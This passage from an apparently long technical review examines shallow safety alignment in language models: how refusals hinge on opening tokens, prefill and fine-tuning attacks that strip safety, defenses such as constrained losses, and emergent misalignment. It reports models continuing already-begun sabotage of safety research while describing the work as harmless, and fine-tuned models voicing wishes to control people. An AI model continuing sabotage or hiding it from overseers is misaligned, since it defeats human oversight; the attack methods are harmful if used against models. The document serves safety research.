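The hypothesis is then that, given a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many otherwise complex tasks. In tests on mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs of about 151 kilobytes achieved strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes, while already fine-tuned models needed far less. Program length measures how much information an adaptation requires but doesn't show where in a response it acts, since a few kilobytes could change the first word of every answer or one critical word in the middle.

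### Moving the decision later in the text

In the curves for ordinary chatbots, the refusal decision coincides with the opening of the response. *ShallowDefend* separates the two by using a system prompt that tells the model to write an assessment, then a decision word such as COMPLY or REFUSE, then a reply. Reinforcement learning applies its reward to the last turn of a conversation in which an attacker has gradually worked toward a harmful request. The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had already received general fine-tuning, so its curves show the effect of additional training, not the full difference from a pretrained model.

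It compares three versions of each model: trained with the prompt, untrained with the prompt, and untrained without it. The peak around the decision, described earlier, is in the divergence between the trained and untrained versions with the prompt. Both differed sharply from the version without the prompt at the first token and stayed different throughout. An untrained model can follow the prompt's format, so the format alone does not explain the peak.

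The peak is harder to interpret because the text contained no assessment or decision. All three versions processed replies that the model had written without the special prompt. The position marked as the decision is where the model normally places one in its own responses. The curve therefore shows that the trained and untrained versions disagree most at about that depth, even on text without a decision. Comparing them on responses that include a decision would be a more direct test.

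Direct interventions give stronger evidence. When the researchers wrote REFUSE into the response, even the untrained models replied safely to all 104 test attacks, much as a supplied refusal had made Qi and colleagues' base models safer. Removing the decision line from the format, while keeping the assessment and the training, reduced safety more than any other change they tried. The resulting model did worse against human-written attacks than the original model with no defense.

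The researchers also applied the training signal only to the assessment and the decision, not to any token of the reply. This made the model more robust than training on the full response did, without making its answers worse, although it refused somewhat more harmless requests. When the reply follows from an earlier decision, training only on that decision can be enough to change the reply.

### What a divergence curve cannot settle

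The measurements differ in the text they use, which limits how far one can compare their curves:

| Study | Text that both models read | Where the divergence was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Harmful answers by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo | First few tokens |
| Qi, Qiu and colleagues | Replies to general instructions | Early tokens, then a decline |
| *Sparse but Critical*, reinforcement learning | The trained model's mathematics solutions | Start, with scattered later peaks |
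| *Sparse but Critical*, SFT | The trained model's mathematics solutions | Start, but raised throughout |
| *ShallowDefend* | Ordinary replies to attacks, without a decision | Around the usual position of the decision |

The same two models could produce different divergence curves on different texts. On a refusal, the base model already continues much as the tuned model would, so the later divergence should be low. On a harmful answer, a low curve means the tuned model continues much as the base model would, which is usually bad for safety. An answer from an unrelated model may contain phrases that neither model would write, so their divergence on it may have little to do with harm.

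Low divergence therefore need not mean unsafe behavior. Even on harmful text, small differences can accumulate. Suppose that at every token the tuned model has a 2% chance of breaking off with an apology, while the base model's chance is 0.01%. The divergence at each position is then

$$0.02 \log \frac{0.02}{0.0001} + 0.98 \log \frac{0.98}{0.9999} \approx 0.09$$

This would look almost flat on a graph whose first point is at 2 or 3. Yet the tuned model has an 87% chance of breaking off within 100 tokens (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), compared with 1% for the base model.

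High divergence does not guarantee recovery. In *ShallowDefend*, adding the prompt to an untrained Llama model produced a large divergence at every position but raised its average rate of safe replies only from 59.9% to 66.3%. Training then raised the rate to 90.4%, even though the divergence it added shrank after the decision.

Much of the divergence can also be stylistic. *EOPSA* (2026), which presents a safety-training method that teaches a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities, sorted the tokens on which the two models differed by function. Tokens that changed the direction of a response, stated an intention or named a risk made up 29.0% of the total and accounted for 48.3% of the KL divergence. These safety-related tokens contributed more than twice as much per token as the others on average, but function words and other stylistic differences still accounted for slightly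 over half of the divergence.

A token such as "I" may show high divergence because of the word itself or because it often comes first. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to separate these two effects, using 500 responses to harmful prompts. For each frequent token, it calculates the average divergence at the positions where the token occurs and subtracts this from the token's own average. The difference is the part that position does not explain. A similar correction would make it easier to tell whether safety training changes the openings of responses in general or particular words that tend to appear there.

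In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are similarly cautious about mechanisms. They treat it as a hypothesis, tied to particular models and interventions, that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. The divergence curves cannot settle that question because they compare only the models' output probabilities. They also cannot show what a tuned model would do if it had to continue a harmful answer by itself, because the next token at every position comes from the fixed text.

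## How safety-trained models behave when a response starts harmfully

If safety training mainly changes the opening of a response, a model that doesn't open with a refusal should continue much as the base model would. Researchers test this by writing a harmful opening and letting the model continue. In small open models, the responses usually stay harmful. There is less evidence on the newest commercial models, and it is more mixed.

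### The length of the supplied opening

Qi and colleagues ran this test on the tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using the harmful answers from their divergence measurements. They gave each model the first k tokens of a harmful answer and had it generate the rest. When k was zero, the models almost never answered harmfully. As k grew, the share of harmful answers rose quickly to over 50%.

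A simple calculation shows why the rise can be so steep. Let s_t be the probability that the model turns to a safe answer at token t, if it has not already done so. When someone supplies the first k tokens of a response of length T, the chance of a harmful answer is

$$H(k) = \prod_{t=k+1}^{T} (1 - s_t)$$

Suppose that s_t is 0.97 at the first token and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at the next three, and that the rest of the response adds one more 30% chance of turning back. Then:

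| Tokens supplied (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer, H(k) | 0.6% | 20% | 39% | 56% | 70% |

This hypothetical model appears almost perfectly safe when it chooses its own first token, but a harmful answer is 33 times as likely when someone else chooses that token. Its later safeguards have some effect, but they are too weak to matter much without the first one.

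The result is consistent with the claim that the base model still determines later tokens, but proving it would require knowing how often the base models answer harmfully after the same openings. Even with no opening supplied, the Llama base model gave no harmful answer in 31% of cases and the Gemma base model in 15%, so the tuned models' remaining safe answers may not be due to safety training at all.

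### Optimized inputs and unusual sampling settings

An attacker who cannot write part of the response can still try to make a compliant opening more likely by adding text to the request. Some attacks choose this text with a search algorithm. Finding text that produces an entire harmful answer would be hard, so the search usually aims only to make a short compliant opening likely. Qi and colleagues argue that this is enough because safety training has barely changed how the model continues after such an opening.

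*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that one such attack, GCG, succeeded on 34.5% of 200 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Three attacks that alter the prompt in other ways succeeded on between 0.5% and 7.5%. This gap would be expected if the opening is the weak point, but GCG also has access to the model's weights, which two of the other attacks do not. GCG's optimized text also stays in the prompt throughout the response, so it could weaken later safeguards as well as the first one.

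Sampling settings control how often a model picks less likely tokens. If a refusal depends on a few opening tokens, then unusual settings, or simply many attempts, will eventually produce a different opening. In the earlier two-choice example, the model complied only 2% of the time, which made 1.9% of its responses harmful. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful response is

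$$1 - (1 - 0.019)^{100} \approx 85\%$$

If compliance led to harm only 11% of the time instead of 95%, the figure would be about 20%. Better recovery late in a response therefore helps even against an attacker who doesn't directly edit the response. Qi and colleagues found that training for such recovery also improved robustness to optimized inputs and unusual sampling settings, which supports the idea that both attacks exploit the same weakness.

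### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Safety-trained models can still give a harmful answer after a response has begun with a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tests this by giving models a refusal cut off at a random point, followed by a short piece of a harmful answer, and having them continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it both gave harmful answers in more than 75% of cases. The rate generally rose with the length of the harmful text, though even ten tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

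The paper also compares the two positions directly, in a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with extra training on ordinary refusals and general instructions:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers, text at the start (%) | Harmful answers, text inside a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 75 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| 100 | 84.3 | 85.8 |

The columns differ by no more than the variation between training runs, so the refusal before the harmful text gave no measurable protection. More training on ordinary refusals had not solved the problem either.

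This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that even base models usually stay safe after a supplied refusal, because in their test the refusal was the last thing the model had read. When harmful text follows the refusal, the model continues from the harmful text, which is more recent evidence of where the response is going. A refusal therefore doesn't reliably keep the model safe once someone else can write part of the response.

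The result is consistent with shallow alignment, since text written by someone else bypasses the model's choice at the opening wherever that text appears. But it undermines depth, a number of tokens counted from the start, as a measure of safety. A model might recover from any harmful opening of up to 50 tokens and still fail when 25 harmful tokens follow a refusal. The paper reports such a gap in models trained only on harmful openings.

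The paper instead proposes a measure that applies to any partial response τ, consisting of the prompt and everything written so far:

$$\Phi(\tau) = \log p(h \mid \tau) - \log p(r \mid \tau)$$

Here h is a harmful continuation and r is a refusal. A positive Φ means that the harmful continuation is more likely than the refusal under the model. Unlike depth, Φ can differ between two responses of the same length, as the experiment requires. However, Φ compares only particular sentences, so it can miss cases where the model would return to safety in other words.

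The practical danger is narrower than the percentages suggest, because anyone who can insert text into the middle of a response can usually write its opening too. Inserting it later therefore gives an attacker little extra power. Without an attacker, the model would have to write the harmful text itself after refusing. This seems to be rare, since Qi and colleagues' tuned models never gave a harmful answer when someone supplied only a refusal. The result matters more for defenses that monitor or protect only the first few tokens.

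### What developers let callers supply

People who run an open model on their own computers can start its response with any text they like. Whether users of a commercial model can do this depends on the developer's interface. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found 22 models that accepted supplied or altered responses through OpenRouter, a service offering models from many companies.

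Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once promoted prefilling. Its documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* described it as a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions, fixing the output format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. According to a version of the page with example code for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, prefilling was available only when extended thinking was off.

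According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Mythos Preview and all models from the Claude 4.6 generation onward return an error if a caller supplies the start of the final response. Older models still accept it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic lists on the same page as a current model. Anthropic says it made the change because newer models follow instructions well enough that most uses of the feature are unnecessary. It also acknowledges that callers had used the feature to get around refusals they considered unnecessary.

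The restriction covers only the unfinished final turn. Callers can still add complete assistant messages earlier in a conversation to make it look as if the model has already said something harmful. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further limit, introduced in 2026, on editing the conversation that precedes a block of the model's reasoning. It applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to newer accounts on several other models. It is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. Callers can still edit earlier turns if they let the system drop the reasoning blocks, so the limit offers little protection against invented messages.

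Preventing users from supplying the opening of a response removes an easy attack, but it does not make the model better at recovering from a harmful opening. If the model produces such an opening for another reason, such as an optimized prompt, it continues as it would have without the block.

### Results for recent commercial models

Newer models are much larger than Llama-2-7B-Chat and the Gemma models and have had different safety training, so the rates of 50% or 80% may not apply to them. Most published results for commercial models use other measures, so they cannot be compared directly with these rates.

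Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports on about 2,900 automated test sessions per model. In some sessions, an investigator model inserted complete harmful turns written as if by the tested model, and another model scored the tested model's subsequent behavior from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models but does not consider the behavior entirely new or actively dangerous. Fable 5, the generally available version, also has classifiers that block requests in several high-risk areas, so public users cannot always exploit a weakness in the model.

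Mythos 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on overall susceptibility to misuse. Its weakness showed up specifically when it had to continue from harmful text. Anthropic found a similar split for Claude Sonnet 5, which was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefills. Evidently, a model can get better at handling ordinary harmful requests without getting better at recovering from a harmful start.

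The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a comparable difference in work on AI safety research tasks. None of the Claude models it tested sabotaged a task unprompted. The institute then gave them records of work in which sabotage had already begun:

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 |
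| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Preview | 0 |

In most cases where Mythos Preview continued, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its output. These continuation rates are far below those for small models answering harmful questions, but the tasks are too different to tell how much of the gap comes from better recovery. The result shows that a model with no recorded harmful behavior when it starts from scratch can still continue harmful work that is already under way.

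Wang and colleagues studied whether models return to their own position after someone supplies text that contradicts it. To avoid confusing this with a trained reaction to harmful content, they used harmless choices, such as between independent games and blockbusters. They selected questions that the model consistently answered the same way. When they supplied the start of reasoning for the opposite choice, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from that choice 48.6% of the time. When they supplied about 25 words of the answer itself, their figures imply that it did so less than 20% of the time.

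So a recent commercial model does not always continue the text it receives, but it still strongly tends to continue an answer already under way. The experiment did not directly test harmful requests, where safety training also pushes the model to abandon the answer.

### Measuring recovery instead of first-token refusals

A standard safety test sends a harmful request and checks whether the model refuses, so it measures only H(0). The invented model in the first table has an H(0) of 0.6%. Another model could have the same H(0) by refusing at the first token 99.4% of the time and never recovering from a harmful start. Supplying one harmful token would then raise its rate of harmful answers to 100%. Refusal rates on ordinary harmful requests could not distinguish the two models, however many requests were sent.

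Testing at several positions can. If the supplied text resembles what the model would write itself, the rates at neighboring positions show how much protection each token adds:

$$s_{k+1} = 1 - \frac{H(k)}{H(k+1)}$$

With the table's 0.6% and 20%, this reproduces the 97% at the first token. The most useful comparison is with the base model given the same text, because only recovery beyond the base model's can be attributed to safety training.

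Young formalizes such a test. A model is recoverable to depth T if, at every position up to T, it has at least probability ε of producing a token that signals a return to safety. This must hold for nearly all prefixes in a chosen collection Q. The choice of Q matters as much as the depth, because a model tested only on harmful openings can pass and still fail when harmful text follows a refusal. Q should therefore include both kinds of prefix. Young's signals include words such as "I" and "Sorry", which are easy to count, but "I" can also begin a harmful sentence, so it is safer to judge the whole continuation.

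The judge should also score only what the model adds. Otherwise, even a model that stopped immediately would fail if the supplied text had already passed the harm horizon.

A model may also recognize that someone else wrote the supplied text. If it recovers because it recognizes the test, it might not recover from its own mistakes, and the results would look too good. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on records of misaligned behavior, then asked whether the earlier assistant messages were its own. It correctly disowned them 88% of the time. But across models and types of supplied text, recognition barely correlated with resistance (0.08). Mismatched style mainly affected whether a model recognized foreign text, while disagreement with the content mainly affected whether it changed course.

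Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two separately and making supplied text more realistic. Qi and colleagues' harmful openings, for example, came from a different model and may have been recognizable by their style. Tests of whether a model recognizes text it didn't write also need examples of its own work for comparison. On a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything it was shown, including most of its own successful solutions.

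## How later fine-tuning undoes safety training, and how narrow training spreads

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a safety-trained model again, for example to summarize documents or write database queries. If the model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its response, the new training only has to change those tokens to make the model harmful again. But fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions, which a simple locality claim would not predict.

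### Why a shallow change should be easy to reverse

In the earlier two-choice example, safety training left a model that complied with a harmful request 2% of the time but, once it had complied, continued harmfully 93% of the time. If someone then fine-tunes this model on harmful answers, the SFT signal, one minus the probability the model gives the choice in the training data, is 0.98 at the opening and 0.07 at the continuation. Nearly all the training goes into reversing the opening refusal, the one choice that kept the model safe, because the model was already likely to continue harmfully after complying.

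A second strong safeguard can add little protection. In the same example, the exact optimum made both harmful choices unlikely, at 12% and 11%, so SFT on harmful answers produces a strong training signal on both at once. If each choice has its own weight, bringing this model to 60% harm takes only about 8% more training than the shallow model needs.

Many weak safeguards can be more durable. The earlier model with a 2% chance of breaking off at every token finishes 13% of 100-token harmful answers, and the signal at each token is only 0.02. If each position has its own weights, the training that brings the shallow model to 60% harm would raise this figure only to 16%. But if all 100 positions share one weight, the small signals add up and the figure rises to 86%. Deeper safety training is therefore not always harder to undo. When Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings,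 it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though often less so than the original.

### Six updates on harmful examples

Qi and colleagues tracked this reversal token by token as they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The loss and the size of the gradient were both much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The per-token KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model also grew fastest at those first tokens.

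| Updates | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | 1.5 | 22.4 | 76.4 | 87.9 |

With 64 examples per update, six updates amount to three or four passes through the data. This speed fits the shallow account, but the curves alone do not show that the changes at the opening caused the harm. Small changes at the hundreds of later tokens in a harmful answer could also have contributed.

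### Holding the first five tokens in place

To test the cause, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that limits change at chosen positions:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here π_aligned is the safety-trained model before the new fine-tuning, and β_t sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight:

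$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the start the two models agree and the weight is 1. As training makes a token more likely than it was, the weight falls, so the loss slows further change but never reverses the change already made. A larger β_t makes the weight fall faster. Once a token's probability has risen tenfold, the weight is 0.89 with β_t = 0.1, 0.48 with β_t = 0.5 and only 0.02 with β_t = 2.

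Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After training on the harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary SFT. For Gemma the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Varying β_t in Llama-2 shows where the protection came from:

| Constraint | Harmful answers after training on harmful examples (%) | Accuracy after training on math problems (%) |
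|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | 88.9 | 41.7 |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2 | 39.4 |
| β = 0.1, but stronger on the first five tokens | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2 | 34.8 |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The second and third rows differ only in how strongly the loss constrains the first five tokens, yet harmful answers fall from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is good causal evidence that the attack works by changing the opening. Constraining every token equally at 0.5 protected nearly as well against this attack but reduced mathematics performance more. On the other ordinary tasks, constraining the opening lowered scores by less than two points in either model.

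The test doesn't show that fine-tuning changed only the opening. A model that rarely complies is rarely harmful, so the constraint would protect it on ordinary requests even if fine-tuning had altered every later token. The constraint might not help when someone else supplies a harmful opening.

Protection was weaker against two other kinds of harmful data. After training to present themselves as absolutely obedient, Llama-2 still gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time and Gemma 9.1%. After training that tied harmful answers to a hidden trigger phrase, Llama-2 gave them 10.9% of the time when the trigger was present, though Gemma did so only 1.9% of the time. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, showed that protecting only the opening tokens does not stop every harmful fine-tune.

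### Safety loss from harmless data

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data contain nothing harmful. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a summarization dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. Training on database queries raised the rate to 15.4%. Gemma's rate barely changed after training on the same tasks, staying below 3%.

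Qi and colleagues suggest that the opening of the response also plays a part here. Chat training makes a model very confident in stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples begin directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, which may disrupt refusals as a side effect. Consistent with this, most of the damage occurred within ten updates. By then the rate of harmful answers had reached 22.1% for summarization and 13.6% for database queries, and more than 600 updates raised it only slightly further.

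A simpler remedy than the constrained loss follows from this. Qi and colleagues had raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates when using their loss, because the constraint has no effect until the model has begun to change. Their main comparison with ordinary SFT did not include this warm-up, but they later tested the two separately in Llama-2:

| Training data | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained, no warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
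|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient persona | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |

The numbers are percentages of harmful answers. On the harmless tasks, warm-up alone gave almost all the benefit, so those results provide little evidence about the constraint. On the harmful data, warm-up alone was not enough, but the constraint worked much less well without warm-up.

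Pretraining affects how a model behaves after it loses its safety training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, studied this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where the only harmful requests asked which drug would cause a given injury. They pretrained small models from scratch without any text that answered such requests, then trained them to refuse. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks still succeeded 43.2% of the time, because the models could infer the answers from text about side effects. When the pretraining text also included regular, short judgments of whether the preceding passage was safe, and later training kept that format, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought the attack success rate close to zero but cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%.

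### The constraint on newer models

The constrained loss has held up less well in later tests by other researchers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared it with their own method, PACT, on four newer models. They trained each model on 4,500 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. The table gives the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

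| Model and task | Ordinary SFT (%) | Constrained loss (%) | PACT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 77.0 | 34.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the constraint also erased the benefit of the math training, leaving accuracy at 56%, compared with 82% after ordinary SFT. This did not happen in the other three models. The experiments are not an exact replication, because they used more harmful data than Qi and colleagues did, trained LoRA matrices and used a different judge. But they show that the near-complete protection in Llama-2 and Gemma does not carry over reliably.

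PACT constrains about 50 tokens that the safety-trained model favors, such as "I" and "cannot", wherever they appear in a response. A test of PACT's components on the news task suggests that the choice of tokens matters less than what the safety-trained model reads when it serves as the reference. Restricting a general KL penalty to these tokens lowered harmful answers only from 73% to 69%, and giving the most important tokens more weight brought the rate to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from mixing in predictions that the reference model makes without seeing the user's request. Because its alignment is shallow, the reference model no longer strongly favors a refusal when it reads a harmful answer in full context, so matching only those predictions preserves little safety.

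### Theories of how alignment reverts

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how one SFT update changes the probability that a model answers safely. SFT pushes the logits by the difference between the training text's next-token distribution, p, and the model's own. Let s be the probability, after a given prefix, that the finished answer will be safe. Let π⁺ be the model's next-token distribution in the cases where the answer turns out safe, and π⁻ the distribution in the other cases. If safe and harmful answers use different next tokens, and updates to one token do not affect another, the change in safety is proportional to s(1−s) times

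$$\underbrace{(\pi^+ - \pi^-) \cdot p}_{\text{driving force}} \; \underbrace{- \, s \sum_i (\pi^+_i)^2 + (1-s) \sum_i (\pi^-_i)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}$$

The driving force is positive when the training text resembles the model's safe answers. The rebound force pushes a mostly safe model toward harm and a mostly harmful one toward safety. The rebound force acts only during training. The two forces cancel if the training text matches the model's own answers.

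Each sum of squares measures how narrow a set of answers is. It is 1 if every safe answer has the same next token, and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. A model that is 95% safe has a rebound force about ten times as strong with one fixed refusal as with ten varied ones, if harmful answers are equally varied in both cases. This may help explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose refusals nearly always open the same way, lost its safety so quickly.

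Huang and colleagues tested this prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals, from a fixed template to a wide range of styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later data contained only ordinary instructions. A few updates on benign data also largely removed misalignment that earlier training had caused. But when Huang and colleagues repeated that earlier training, models that had received more of it the first time relearned the misaligned behavior faster, even though all of them started the repeat with similar scores.

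They present these results only as consistent with the theory, since nobody can measure the two forces directly in a large model. Their explanation of shallow alignment is less convincing. They suggest that early tokens matter most because short prefixes are more probable than long ones, but the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to one, so later positions have just as much total weight. The factor s(1−s), which shrinks once the prefix has largely settled whether the answer will be safe, explains the pattern better and agrees with Young's account.

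### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. When they asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm or control people. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and presenting the insecure code as teaching material largely prevented it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

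Every training example was code written in response to a coding request, so the training never directly optimized answers to questions about power or boredom. Those answers must have changed through the shared weights. This spillover between entirely different conversations altered the content of the answers, not just their wording.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the training did more than undo a shallow layer of refusals, as the earlier experiments had done. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. The effect also appeared after training on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It appeared in the reasoning model o3-mini when reinforcement learning rewarded incorrect answers, so a model can become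 misaligned without harmful text to copy.

Some of the behavior that spreads seems to come from pretraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found one they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces similar features in open models to web texts about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant internal directions before any misaligned version of the model exists. Narrow training can therefore affect behavior far beyond its own examples while mostly strengthening patterns the model had already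 learned.

Reversing the change took little data. After insecure-code training, 200 benign examples fully suppressed the measured misalignment, much as the rebound theory would predict.

### When a narrow update stays narrow

How far a change spreads depends on how much the new prompts and the training prompts rely on the same weights. Let z be the log-odds of a bad answer. For a small SFT update, the change on a new prompt is a fraction κ of the change on a training prompt:

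$$\kappa = \frac{\nabla_\theta z_{\mathrm{new}} \cdot \nabla_\theta z_{\mathrm{train}}}{\|\nabla_\theta z_{\mathrm{train}}\|^2}$$

Huang and colleagues' full theory contains products of this kind for every pair of positions. If κ is zero, the update stays narrow. Suppose instead that κ is a constant 0.3 and that both prompts start with a 0.7% chance of a bad answer:

| Bad answers on the training task (%) | Bad answers on unrelated prompts (%) |
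|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 88 | 5 |
| 99.3 | 12 |
| 99.97 | 25 |

Most of the spread comes after the model has nearly mastered the task. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar pattern in a study of GPT-4o and 12 open models. In the open models that became misaligned, an average of 93% of the task learning came before misalignment appeared. By update 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% to 100% of the task but was not significantly more misaligned than a version trained on secure code. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of seven runs while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

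They also found that emergent misalignment was consistent across two training runs in only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The training data also matter, since other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. This makes rates hard to compare across studies. Models with similar overall rates can also misbehave in quite different ways.

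Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a training schedule that would teach Qwen2.5-32B to give risky financial advice without making it more broadly misaligned. No schedule they tried gave meaningfully better broad alignment at the same or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, as the loss fell, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the loss. In the simple model above, the log-odds on unrelated prompts similarly rise in proportion to that logarithm late in training.

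*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that a narrow solution exists and that models can learn it when a KL penalty discourages other changes. Without the penalty, the broad solution reaches a lower loss for the same size of weight change, so ordinary training tends to find it. Keeping an update narrow therefore seems to require a training signal that opposes the spread.

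An update can also spread broadly when the training signal is applied at only one token position. Puri and Prakash trained reward models, which read their score from the last token alone, to prefer harmful medical or financial advice. After training on 1,000 pairs from one field, a Llama-based reward model preferred the harmful answer in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven other fields, up from 0%. Training on politeness instead raised the rate across all fields to only about 10%. When they trained the corresponding language models on the same harmful data, 1% to 8% of answers were misaligned after SFT, and none of 800 were misaligned after DPO.

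The choice of which tokens receive the training signal can still strongly affect how far misalignment spreads. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token of a bad-medical-advice dataset by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. They then trained a new Llama-3.2-1B model with no loss on the top-scoring 40% of tokens, which stayed in the text as context. The model gave misaligned answers to 0.4% of non-medical questions, compared with 8.6% after training on all tokens and 8.0% when a random 40% were masked. In a Qwen model, the rates were 0.1% with the top-scoring tokens masked, 4.5% with full training and 6.4% with random masking.

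In the Llama data, the high-scoring tokens were more often words that expressed unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "safe", than medical terms. Masking them may have worked partly because it removed more of the total loss than random masking did. Each condition also had only one training run. Still, the result suggests that a few tokens can provide most of the training signal that changes a model's behavior outside the training domain.

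The effects of fine-tuning can also look narrow because the test questions are too unlike the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that adding code templates to unrelated questions raised misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained partly on insecure code. Similarly, a model whose training was stopped early can still be misaligned under adversarial prompts. On such prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model.

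## Training that reaches later tokens

If later tokens are unsafe because little training signal reaches them, increasing that signal should help a model recover from a harmful opening. Several experiments show that it does. It is less certain how far the improvement extends beyond the situations in the training data, and how much it worsens the model's performance in ordinary use.

### Recovery examples

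*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) uses the term "refusal position bias" for the lack of late refusals in ordinary safety data. A model trained on such data therefore has to decide whether to refuse based on the request alone, before anything in the response has revealed the harm.

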